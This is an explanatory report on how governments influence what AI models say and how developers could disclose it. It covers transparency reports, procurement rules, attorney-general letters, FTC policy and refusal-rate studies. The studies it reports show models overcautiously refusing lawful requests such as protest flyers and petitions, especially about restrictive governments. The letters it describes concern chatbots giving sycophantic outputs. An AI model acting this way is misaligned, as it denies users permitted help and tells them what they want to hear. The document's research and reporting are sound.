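# Disclosing Government Influence on AI Outputs: Lessons from Platform Transparency Reports

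## What would it mean for an AI developer to report government influence?

Governments regularly ask technology companies to change what people can read. When a court orders an online platform to hide a post in one country, the platform hides it there and includes the order in a count it publishes, usually twice a year. But AI developers have no customary report for disclosing that a ministry asked them to make a language model avoid a subject, whether they agreed or refused.

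Google has published an example of platform reporting that shows both what a court ordered and what the company did. Three court orders required Google to delist 115 web addresses from its search engine and block 157 domains on its public DNS service, which turns website names into network addresses. The court had ruled that the sites infringed broadcasting rights to sports matches. Google delisted 78 of the addresses in France, where it had already delisted the other 37, and blocked all 157 domains for users there.

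The closest platform case to the ministry's request is from Vietnam in August 2026 and appears in Meta's *Case studies*. Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security told Meta to adjust the algorithms of Threads, its text-based social network, to restrict the spread of posts and topics about a 2025 traffic incident. Meta kept certain topics off the app's list of trending subjects in Vietnam, but left the posts in people's feeds and in search. Meta said it did this to keep Threads available in the country. The Vietnamese ministry wanted less of a whole topic, and a request to an AI developer would probably look much the same, but the developer would not have a page like Meta's on which to report it.

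### What a transparency report counts

A transparency report is a company's periodic public account of the demands it receives and how it responds to them. Google was the first large platform to publish one, in 2010. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) divides the modern report into four parts: legal requests for information, legal requests to take content down, intellectual property claims, and enforcement of the company's own rules. Governments are involved mainly in the first two, which are easy to confuse.

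When a government demands user data, such as a name, an email address or private messages, it mostly threatens privacy, and what other people can read stays the same. A demand to remove content would change what they can read, so it mostly threatens free expression, and the government may not care who wrote the material. X, formerly Twitter, publishes separate figures for "information requests" and "removal requests".

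AI developers have copied the first kind of count, of government requests for user data. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* for the second half of 2025 lists two "content requests", covering eight accounts, and 20 "non-content requests", covering 55. A content request here is a legal demand for what a user typed and what the model replied, not a demand to change the reply. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page uses the term the same way. It lists 146 content requests, 620 non-content requests and 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026, all of them for user data.

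The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, partly fills this gap. It requires OpenAI to report orders to act against illegal content, and the company's report covers ChatGPT. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that the company received no such orders in 2025. That figure includes only legally binding orders from authorities in EU member states, so it would exclude an informal request from a European minister or a court order from Asia.

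Others have called for AI transparency reports, but to address different concerns. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI Companies Must Publish Transparency Reports* asks for figures on harms and misuse, including how often chatbots give wrong legal or financial advice or defame people, and how often users get around the filters.

### Kinds of government demand

The term *government demand* covers any request by a public body that a company remove, restrict, add or change content or model behaviour. The definition is broad because governments can influence companies in many ways. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, sorts these into five types in its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* (2025): hard governance, soft governance, investment, procurement and informal influence. For example, a government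 that writes conditions about a model's answers into a purchase contract has made a demand, even though it has not issued a takedown request.

A *formal demand* cites legal authority. For instance, Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent Google three notices under the Online Safety Act 2021 to remove nine web addresses from its search results, and Google delisted all nine in Australia.

*Informal pressure* is a request, threat or promise from officials that cites no binding authority. Americans often call it jawboning. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, wrote to OpenAI threatening to investigate it after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump lowest among recent presidents on antisemitism, according to *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, an article by the free-speech group FIRE. Such a letter can work even if the official would lose in court. The legal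 scholar Evelyn Douek says in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* that winning is often not the main aim. Demands for documents may turn up embarrassing emails, which officials can then use to shame a company into changing its policies.

A *referral* is a report by a public body that content breaks the company's own rules, rather than the law. In X's *About country withheld content*, the company asks police and other officials to make a referral first, and to make a legal request only if X finds that the post does not break its rules.

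*Withholding* means hiding content from users in one country while it stays available elsewhere. In August 2026 Meta described a Saudi demand, backed by an order from the public prosecutor, to restrict 183 accounts, pages and profiles. Some of these carried political satire and reporting on regional conflicts. Meta withheld 91 of the 183 in Saudi Arabia.

Meta removed the other 92 items outright for breaking its own rules. The figures in its *Content Restrictions* cover only items restricted under local law, so they leave out those 92, even though a formal demand prompted the removals. They also leave out referrals. Meta's *How we assess reports of content violating local law* explains that the company removes rule-breaking content everywhere, whoever reported it, and does not count government reports of such content in these figures. Google does count them, so an official who flags the same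 video to both companies may add one to Google's total and nothing to Meta's. This problem would be worse for AI developers because their rules on political topics tend to be broad, and a developer could grant many government requests under a policy it already had.

### Four points at which an answer can change

A developer shapes a large language model's (LLM's) answers in stages, and a government demand can take effect at any of them. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, the panel of outside experts that rules on Meta's content decisions, describes these stages. Four matter most here: the pretraining data, post-training, the system prompt and the output filter. They differ considerably in how many people a change affects and how hard it is to undo.

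Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the web. A government could ask a developer to leave something out of the collection or to put something in. It can also get its own material in without asking, by publishing a lot of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched two public web collections built for pretraining and extracted 118 million articles from state media, a category that ranges from independent public broadcasters like the BBC to outlets under tight government control. State media made up 0.19% of pages in English in 2025, compared with 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. In both Uyghur and Belarusian, government-controlled outlets supplied nearly three fifths of the state media pages. A count of government demands would miss material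 that entered the collections this way, because no demand was made.

A change to the pretraining data affects everyone who uses the model, in every country and in every product that other firms build on it. It is also the hardest change to reverse. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that behaviours from pretraining are harder to remove by post-training than the reverse. Gaps left by filtering the data can also last. *DETER* (2026) describes earlier work in which developers filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data, and the filtering held up against extensive further training meant to overcome it. This result concerns specialist technical knowledge and may not carry over to politics. A massacre or a disputed border is mentioned in news stories, novels and travel guides, so a filter would have far more text to catch.

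Post-training comes later and teaches a model how to answer, what to refuse and what tone to take. If a ministry wanted a model to decline questions about a banned party, this would be a natural stage to do it, since the developer is already deciding what the model should refuse. Here too the change reaches everyone who uses that version of the model. The Oversight Board points out that one model may power the developer's own chatbot, a bank's customer service tool and a coding assistant, and that the firms offering those products may struggle to override a limit in the model itself. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) observes that a limit in the weights then travels with every copy. A limit in the surrounding software, by contrast, applies only to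 the provider's own service.

Post-training is easier to undo than pretraining. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites several studies in which further training quickly weakened or reversed behaviours learned in safety training. But only the developer or someone else who has the weights can train the model further, so a person using a chatbot can't undo its post-training. Government influence that enters at either stage becomes part of the model and is called *training-time influence*.

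The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It affects the users of one product. A business that rents the same model can write its own system prompt. The Oversight Board did so when it tested ten models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services in March 2026, telling each model to be helpful and to follow the user's instructions exactly. The developer can reverse a change by editing the text, and new conversations then run without the old instruction. An instruction could therefore appear before an election and be removed a week later, long before the next half-yearly report.

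An output filter is a separate program that blocks or replaces a model's answer before the user sees it. It affects the service it runs on, and a developer can set it for one country alone, so it is the closest equivalent to withholding a post. Switching the filter off reverses its effect. The Board switched off the optional filters of both cloud services, and the models still refused some requests for protest flyers and satirical limericks targeting leaders and governments. The *refusal rate* (the share of requests of a given kind that a model declines) was 34% for targets in five places that enforce laws against political criticism and 14% for targets in five places that do not. Because the filters were off and the prompt was neutral, the gap points to the models themselves, although the Board could not tell which stage of training had produced it.

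Governments can also influence answers through web search, which many chatbots use before they answer. Li and colleagues found that giving a model one country's state media as input shifted its answers on territorial disputes towards that country's claims. The model itself had not changed, and a different set of search results would undo the effect.

A developer that receives a demand from one country can comply with a filter or system prompt that applies only to users there. It can also comply through training, but that changes the answers people get worldwide unless the developer keeps a separate version of the model for that country. Platforms don't face quite the same choice, because hiding a post in Turkey doesn't stop people in Chile from reading it.

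Counting is harder as well. According to Google's *Government requests to remove content*, the company will consider a request only if it is in writing, identifies the content as specifically as possible and explains why the content is illegal. Google may well turn down a request that lists no web address, and a ministry could hardly list the address of an answer that no model has written yet. According to Liu and colleagues, a restriction on a platform applies to an item, so people can find and count deleted posts, whereas a restriction on a model applies to requests, in every possible phrasing, and only the user who is refused sees it.

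### The question in dispute

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose and explain their responses to government requests at every stage, from training to deployment. It is unclear whether such reports could capture influence that enters during training. The Board could not determine what caused the refusals it measured, and *Chilling Political Dissent*, a commentary from the American think tank AEI, treats it as unresolved whether companies are complying with direct requests at all. If most refusals come from slanted training text and companies' own caution about the law, developers will have few demands to report, and reports that show none might reassure people who have good reason to worry. One can reply that nobody will know how many demands there are until somebody counts them. The platforms' record doesn't settle whether reporting would help. Bommasani and colleagues note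 that platforms largely choose what to measure, that outsiders rarely get enough access to check the figures, and that some critics see the reports as marketing. Some courts also forbid companies to reveal that an order exists, and Google has a category for such orders. Developers can disclose demands without regular reports, as OpenAI did in June 2026 when it said in a blog post that it had limited the release of a new model at the US government's request (Bernama, *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request*, 2026). But then the public learns only of the demands that a developer chooses to mention.

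## How do governments shape what AI models say?

Most known government attempts to change a model's answers came to light because the government announced them, in a law, a purchasing rule or a letter with a press release. The record therefore leans towards pressure that officials were willing to make public. Quieter requests emerge later, through a subpoena or a leak, or never. Such requests do seem to exist, since *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes a call on which companies, academics and civil society groups discussed, among other things, companies' difficulty in responding to demands to restrict AI content or functionality.

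### Five kinds of intervention

The Global Network Initiative classifies government interventions in a grid, with the ways a government can act along one side. Hard governance means binding laws, regulations and court rulings, while soft governance means voluntary standards and guidelines. Investment covers public money and incentives that steer private money. Procurement covers what governments buy and the conditions they set for their own use of AI. Informal influence, the loosest category, includes threats, commercial diplomacy and officials who move between government and industry.

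The other side of the grid is the stage at which the government acts. Infrastructure means chips, data centres, energy and other inputs. Development means collecting data, then designing, training and testing a model. Deployment means everything after release, including later updates. The Initiative found examples for all fifteen combinations:

| | Infrastructure | Development | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
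| Hard governance | Export controls on AI chips | EU copyright duties for training data | EU bans on certain uses of AI |
| Soft governance | UK zones for building data centres quickly | Australia's AI Ethics Principles | US framework for managing AI risks |
| Investment | EU funding for chip factories | Indian funding for datasets in local languages | Singaporean grants for businesses trying out generative AI |
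| Procurement | Chinese and Russian rules favouring local chips | A US military programme on explaining models' outputs | Canadian impact assessments for automated decisions |
| Informal influence | Chinese officials urging firms to buy local chips | A UK agreement to test models before launch | A letter from members of Congress to xAI about its chatbot Grok |

Much of this has little to do with what a model says. An export control on chips affects who can train a large model but hardly affects what the model will say about a president, and the Initiative itself calls the effects of infrastructure policy on expression indirect and diffuse. Investment can influence outputs somewhat more directly. South Korea's government runs an AI Hub that supplies resources for Korean-language models, and whoever chooses the texts has some say in what those models learn. But supplying Korean text is much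 less direct than dictating what a model says about Korean politics. Governments most clearly try to shape the answers themselves through binding rules, procurement and informal pressure.

### Binding rules

China has the most direct rules. According to the Global Network Initiative, China requires developers to embed "core socialist values" in their training datasets. Before release, a developer must file a security self-assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and obtain a licence. After release, the developer is strictly liable (liable even if it took every reasonable care) for any unlawful text the model produces.

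In 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical standard that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. In effect, the government sets target refusal rates, which a developer can meet through post-training, an output filter or both.

A developer that wants to offer its model to the public in China has to comply with rules that anyone can read. But those rules don't show how the regulator deals with a particular developer, such as whether officials sent a model back because of its answers about Tibet. Strict liability can also change answers without any request from officials, because a nervous developer may make its model refuse more than the law requires. A transparency report like those published by platforms would capture this influence poorly because it counts individual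 orders. A developer could truthfully report none from China while complying with all of these rules.

Russia, like China, restricts outputs according to its own definition of illegal content, which includes requirements of political and ideological alignment. China, Russia and Turkey have blocked some AI services entirely. A government willing to block services has leverage over the ones it allows. Vietnam had similar leverage over Meta, which limited trending topics to keep Threads available.

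Democracies also regulate training data and outputs, though mostly without favoring particular opinions. The EU's AI Act applies copyright duties to training data, and France and Italy have taken legal action over the use of personal data in training. India, like the EU and China, requires labels on AI-generated content. Copyright rules can still affect a model's answers, since a developer may exclude a whole newspaper archive to avoid a dispute. Unlike a duty to reflect socialist values, a copyright rule applies regardless of the archive's politics, but a user who gets a less complete answer can't tell which kind of rule caused it.

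### What the US government buys

The United States has no comparable law on what models may say about politics, but its government can influence developers through its very large purchasing budget. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. According to *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the order limits federal agencies to language models built on the principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It rules out models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an example.

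The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) followed in December 2025 with detailed instructions. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to put the requirements into new contracts, existing contracts and their own purchasing policies, according to GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*. Agencies should label the contract terms as material to a vendor's eligibility and payment, so a vendor that falls short could lose the contract. Departments have since written their own instructions, such as the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), which applies the guidance to its purchases.

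The guidance also lets agencies ask a vendor about a model's pretraining and post-training, its evaluations, the controls offered to organisations and any changes made by third parties, depending on how they will use the model. Agencies should not force a vendor to hand over the model's weights, as Government Executive (2025) reported, and they should expect less information from a reseller than from the original developer. An agency could presumably use these questions to find out whether a foreign government had prompted a change in post-training. But the vendor would give its answers to the agency, and the public might never see them.

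It is hard to say how much the order has changed any model. A developer could comply by writing a system prompt for government users or by changing the post-training of a model that everybody uses. The Global Network Initiative classifies the order under deployment because it concerns what agencies buy, but a change in post-training would belong to development. The Initiative also reports concerns that nobody has explained how to define bias objectively or show that a model has none. Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, criticises the guidance as too lenient because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny. If Hickok is right, a vendor might pass by describing the model it already has.

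A government can also use its position as a customer to press a developer over how its model may be used, rather than what opinions the model expresses. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift contract restrictions on using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The public learned of the demand because the two sides fought over it openly. The dispute did not concern what Claude tells ordinary users about politics, but pressure over a model's uses can overlap with pressure over what it says. Developers enforce some limits on use by training a model to refuse, so a customer who wants such a limit removed may be asking for a differently trained model.

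### Pressure by letter

In 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI about chatbots' rankings of Donald Trump against other presidents on antisemitism. He had no contract to offer the companies and relied on consumer protection law. He argued that they present their chatbots as sources of undistorted fact, so a misleading answer may deceive customers. But how presidents compare on antisemitism is clearly a matter of judgement.

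Besides an explanation, Bailey's letters demanded "all documents" about suppressing or down-ranking any input to produce a curated response, according to Platformer. That could cover nearly everything a company has written about training its models. Bailey announced the campaign in a press release. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or did not reply, and at that point none of the companies had publicly defended its right to give such answers. It is therefore unclear whether any of them changed a model.

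Bailey had earlier taken the opposite side as a lead plaintiff in *Murthy v. Missouri*, suing the Biden administration for pressing social networks to remove posts about COVID-19 vaccines and other topics. The Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they could not prove that the pressure had harmed them. This is partly a disclosure problem, because people who never learn why a post disappeared will struggle to show that an official was responsible. A user whose chatbot gives a blander answer has even less evidence.

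Republicans in Congress say that the Biden administration pressed AI developers as well. The House Judiciary Committee made the allegation in a December 2024 report, and in March 2025 its chairman, Jim Jordan, wrote to 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. According to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, he requested all documents and communications with the administration about moderating or suppressing content. Jordan cited the committee's oversight role and its work on possible legislation as his authority for the request.

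The best-known Biden-era intervention was public and looks milder. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on testing products before release, cybersecurity, and trust measures such as watermarks and reports on what models can do. On their face, these had nothing to do with political opinions. The Global Network Initiative nevertheless groups them with jawboning. It says they were framed mostly around safety and rights, but warns that governments can use the same informal methods, backed by a threat of regulation, to coerce companies into changing their models.

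Congressional investigators can uncover government pressure that no company reports. The House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) summarises findings the committee published in February 2026. Using companies' private documents obtained by subpoena, committee staff concluded that the European Commission had repeatedly pressed social media platforms, in more than 100 closed-door meetings since 2020, to change their moderation rules worldwide. The companies were platforms, not AI developers, and the account comes from a committee that is arguing for a position. Still, if the meetings went as described, ordinary takedown figures would miss this kind of pressure, because officials can discuss a company's rules without asking it to remove a particular post. Such figures would likewise miss discussions about an AI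 model's refusal policy.

### Child safety through the same channel

Attorneys general of both parties have sent letters much like Bailey's for a purpose few people would call censorship. On 9 December 2025, a large group of state attorneys general (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, about sycophantic and delusional outputs. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear, for example by validating their doubts or fuelling their anger. The letter cited news reports linking chatbots to several deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old, and described bots with adult personas pursuing romantic relationships with children.

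The attorneys general asked for 16 changes, several of which concerned how models are trained. They blamed part of the problem on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method that uses people's ratings of answers to adjust the model, because raters may reward agreement over truth. They wanted the companies to instruct raters about sycophancy, test models before release, allow outside audits and recall products they could not fix. They also wanted models to stop encouraging self-harm, drug use, violence or secrecy from parents when talking to children.

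The attorneys general cited state laws on defective products, warnings, deceptive practices and children's privacy, along with some criminal laws. They could sue under those laws, but the letter was not an order, so it is hard to classify as either a formal demand or informal pressure. The companies had until 16 January 2026 to confirm that they would comply. The attorneys general published the letter but asked the companies to email their replies to four staff members, so the public can see every demand but not what any company agreed to.

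One of the 16 items comes close to a disclosure that could reveal government influence. The attorneys general want a company that detects sycophantic or delusional outputs to publish the specific changes it makes in response to training data, fine-tuning and evaluations. Officials would have asked for those training changes, although the company might not mention the officials.

The attorneys general define a delusional output too broadly, as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user". That wording would cover a chatbot that assures a man in crisis that his delusions are real, but also one whose view of a president annoys an official. Bailey complained that the chatbots had given "deeply misleading answers" in the presidential rankings. Both letters rely on consumer protection law, and both could lead a company to change post-training for everyone.

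Binding rules can work this way too. The Global Network Initiative notes that Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to use "proactive technologies" to moderate content, and that Vietnam requires the use of AI to quickly detect and remove "toxic content". The tools are similar, but what they remove depends on what each government considers harmful.

The Initiative uses a test from international human rights law to separate acceptable demands from unacceptable ones. A restriction on expression must rest on a clear and public law, serve a recognised purpose such as public health or the rights of others, and be the least intrusive way to achieve it. The request about grooming and self-harm serves a recognised purpose and is fairly narrow. A general demand to eliminate misleading answers meets the test less well, and it is hard to see what recognised purpose would require pressure over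 a president's ranking. Even the child-safety letter is weak on the first part of the test, because informal requests rarely come with the notice and procedures that part requires. Applying the test requires knowing what the official asked for, so a report that gave only the number of letters from attorneys general would not show the difference between the two campaigns.

### Consumer law at the federal level

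The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has proposed its own version of the idea that a slanted chatbot deceives its users. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to explain how the law applies when states require developers to alter the "truthful outputs" of their models. The FTC (2026) released a proposed policy statement in July 2026 after a 2–0 vote and took public comments until the end of the month.

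The FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy is based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the reasoning. Companies market AI systems as accurate and objective, and consumers expect them to be, so a company that deliberately steers answers towards some other goal without saying so may be deceiving its customers. Honest mistakes caused by the technology's limits generally don't count as deception. The FTC's main target is Colorado's AI law, under which developers may be liable for discriminatory outcomes when their customers use a model. In the FTC's view, this could push developers to distort answers, and federal law would override the state's where the two conflict.

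According to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company may avoid deception by truthfully telling users that its model puts other objectives ahead of what they asked for or would expect. The disclosure would have to be prominent, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

The FTC includes changes made under political pressure among its examples of steering. A developer that softened its model's answers after a call from a governor's office, without disclosing it, would therefore risk enforcement. So the proposal gives companies a reason to disclose government influence, even though it is itself a government attempt to influence what models say. I would not count on the FTC to apply it to pressure from the White House.

 

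Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth and that the FTC should withdraw the proposal. To show that a company steered its model away from accuracy, the agency would often have to decide what the accurate answer is, and some questions, such as how to rank presidents, don't have one. The FTC could reply that it would be policing the company's hidden aim, not the answer. That reply is stronger when the company's internal documents record the aim than when officials infer it from answers they dislike.

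There is also little evidence yet of the conduct the FTC has in mind. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. The exception is a conventional case about a company that exaggerated what its conversational AI tool could do. Clay Calvert, writing for AEI, contrasts the FTC's mostly hypothetical examples with the refusals that the Oversight Board measured.

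### Testing before release

Government testers may see a model before the public does, which makes testing a possible channel of influence. The evidence so far covers who controls the testers, but not any changes they have asked developers to make. In Britain, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to give the government's AI Safety Institute early access to their most advanced models, although no law required it. The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department.

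In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The story is consistent with an earlier report by The Information, relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and technology director and the national cyber director.

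Critics fear that the White House could politicise the centre's decisions, or that someone could alter or tone down its findings to please the industry. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which would help because its $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Neither side alleges that testers have asked a company to change a political answer.

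But such a request would be unusually hard to detect. If a developer changed its model before launch, there would be no earlier public version to compare it with. A company that wanted a smooth release or a federal contract would also have good reason to agree. CAISSI's published reports might have offered clues about what its testers were looking for, but the centre has stopped publishing them, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

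## Can tests of a model's answers reveal government influence?

Anyone can question a chatbot and compare the answers without the developer's permission, so testing is the obvious way to look for government influence that no company has disclosed. Researchers have found large differences in how models treat different governments, but it is much harder to tell whether any government asked for those differences.

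### The Oversight Board's test

The Oversight Board tested whether national laws against criticising leaders show up in the answers of models used worldwide. In March 2026 it queried ten models from six companies (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) from an internet address in Australia, asking about ten other jurisdictions. The Board calls Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey restrictive because they actively enforce laws that punish criticism of the authorities. It calls Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US permissive because they have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

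In each jurisdiction the Board chose four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. It used seven prompts for each target. Two asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against it, and whether the user should support it. Two asked for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so the Board sent every prompt five times. Of the 14,000 requests, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses.

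Software classified each response as a refusal or as compliance, and its decisions matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time on a separate sample. The Board defined refusal broadly, so a flyer that praised the king and a limerick that contained no criticism both counted as refusals.

The gap in refusals, 14% for permissive jurisdictions against 34% for restrictive ones, comes from the flyers and limericks alone. Using a statistical model that allows for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board also estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions as for permissive ones (95% confidence interval about 2.8 to 27). The gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, presumably because the sample has only ten jurisdictions.

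The other prompts showed no significant gap in refusals between permissive and restrictive jurisdictions. Models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and they refused the violent requests 94% of the time for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones. So the models were not more likely to refuse to discuss restrictive governments in general. They were more likely to refuse when a user asked for critical material to hand out or pass around, and most models refused the flyer more often than the limerick.

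When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to say that a user should support a permissive government than a restrictive one, which does not look like the result of foreign censorship. But they were also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government. The models mentioned risk in their reasoning for 57% of those answers, compared with 12% of the equivalent answers about permissive governments. Protesters' safety may partly explain this, but a user in Brisbane who asked for a protest flyer would still not get one.

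The averages hide a wide spread between models. These are the refusal rates for flyers and limericks that the Board gives for eight of the ten:

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
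| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The ten models refused an average of 34% of requests about restrictive jurisdictions, so the remaining two, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, must have refused about two thirds of them on average. Claude Opus 4 refused many requests about nearly every jurisdiction, including almost half of those about Chile, Japan, the UK and the US.

Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern, because it strongly protects speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, higher than one of the restrictive ones. Averaged over all ten models, the refusal rate was about 24% for Taiwan and 11% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% about the other four. (The Board's table of Taiwan figures seems to assign some numbers to the wrong models, because they match the averages in its text only if the models are listed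 alphabetically. This doesn't affect the Claude figures or the overall averages.) No Taiwanese law explains these refusals. The models may have learned to treat anything related to Taiwan's dispute with China as sensitive.

### Do newer models behave the same way?

Newer versions have replaced the models the Board tested, and the Board warns that its results may not hold for the newer versions. The closest thing to a repeat of the Board's tests is the September 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as well as recent Chinese models such as Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max.

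Liu and colleagues wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about the foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about the invented place. The four American models refused 22.9%, 0.0% and 0.3%, respectively. Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

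This is a cleaner comparison than the Board's, because almost nothing changes here except the place names, while Thailand and Chile differ in many ways besides their speech laws. It also confirms that the problem persists in models newer than the Board's and isn't confined to Chinese developers. But it covers only one restrictive country, so it can't show whether newer models still protect the Thai or Saudi royal families.

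Liu and colleagues also compared requests to express a view with requests to organise other people. The Chinese models refused 32.6% of the first kind and 59.7% of the second. Refusals rose even when the activity supported the government, from 23.6% to 53.7%, but rose only 8 points for gatherings unrelated to politics. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerate much criticism but act quickly against anything that could bring people together, and the models' refusals partly follow that pattern. The American models showed a weaker form of the pattern, with refusals rising from 0.5% to 15.0%.

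When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected in 23% of their political answers, for example by giving heavily qualified advice, compared with about 2% in English. A test that counts only outright refusals in English would miss this.

### State media in the training data

Refusals are the easiest effect to count, but a model can also answer every question and still favour a government. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examines whether state media in the training data causes this bias.

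The researchers started with two sets of Chinese news articles that the state had written or selected. One contained 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and the other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web pages, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest came from elsewhere on the web, so a developer could not remove them just by blocking official websites.

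Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models. They took 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles, gave several OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from general Chinese web text. The models had probably been trained on the articles or copies of them.

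To test whether such text affects answers, Waight and colleagues experimented on Llama 2 13B, a model whose weights Meta has released. They continued its pretraining on scripted news, other state-controlled news about the same subjects and dates, or ordinary Chinese web text. When asked about China's government in Chinese, the model trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of text had weaker effects. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

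This experiment is the best evidence in the study that state media causes a slant, because the researchers controlled the text themselves. However, it probably exaggerates the effect. As the researchers concede in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, models are influenced more by text they have seen recently. The same articles scattered through a full training run might matter less.

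For commercial models, the researchers had to compare answers across languages. If Chinese text carries the slant, a question asked in Chinese should get a more favourable answer than the same question in English. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated into the same language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that had nothing to do with China. Questions from real users produced the same pattern. The difference can be subtle. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition.

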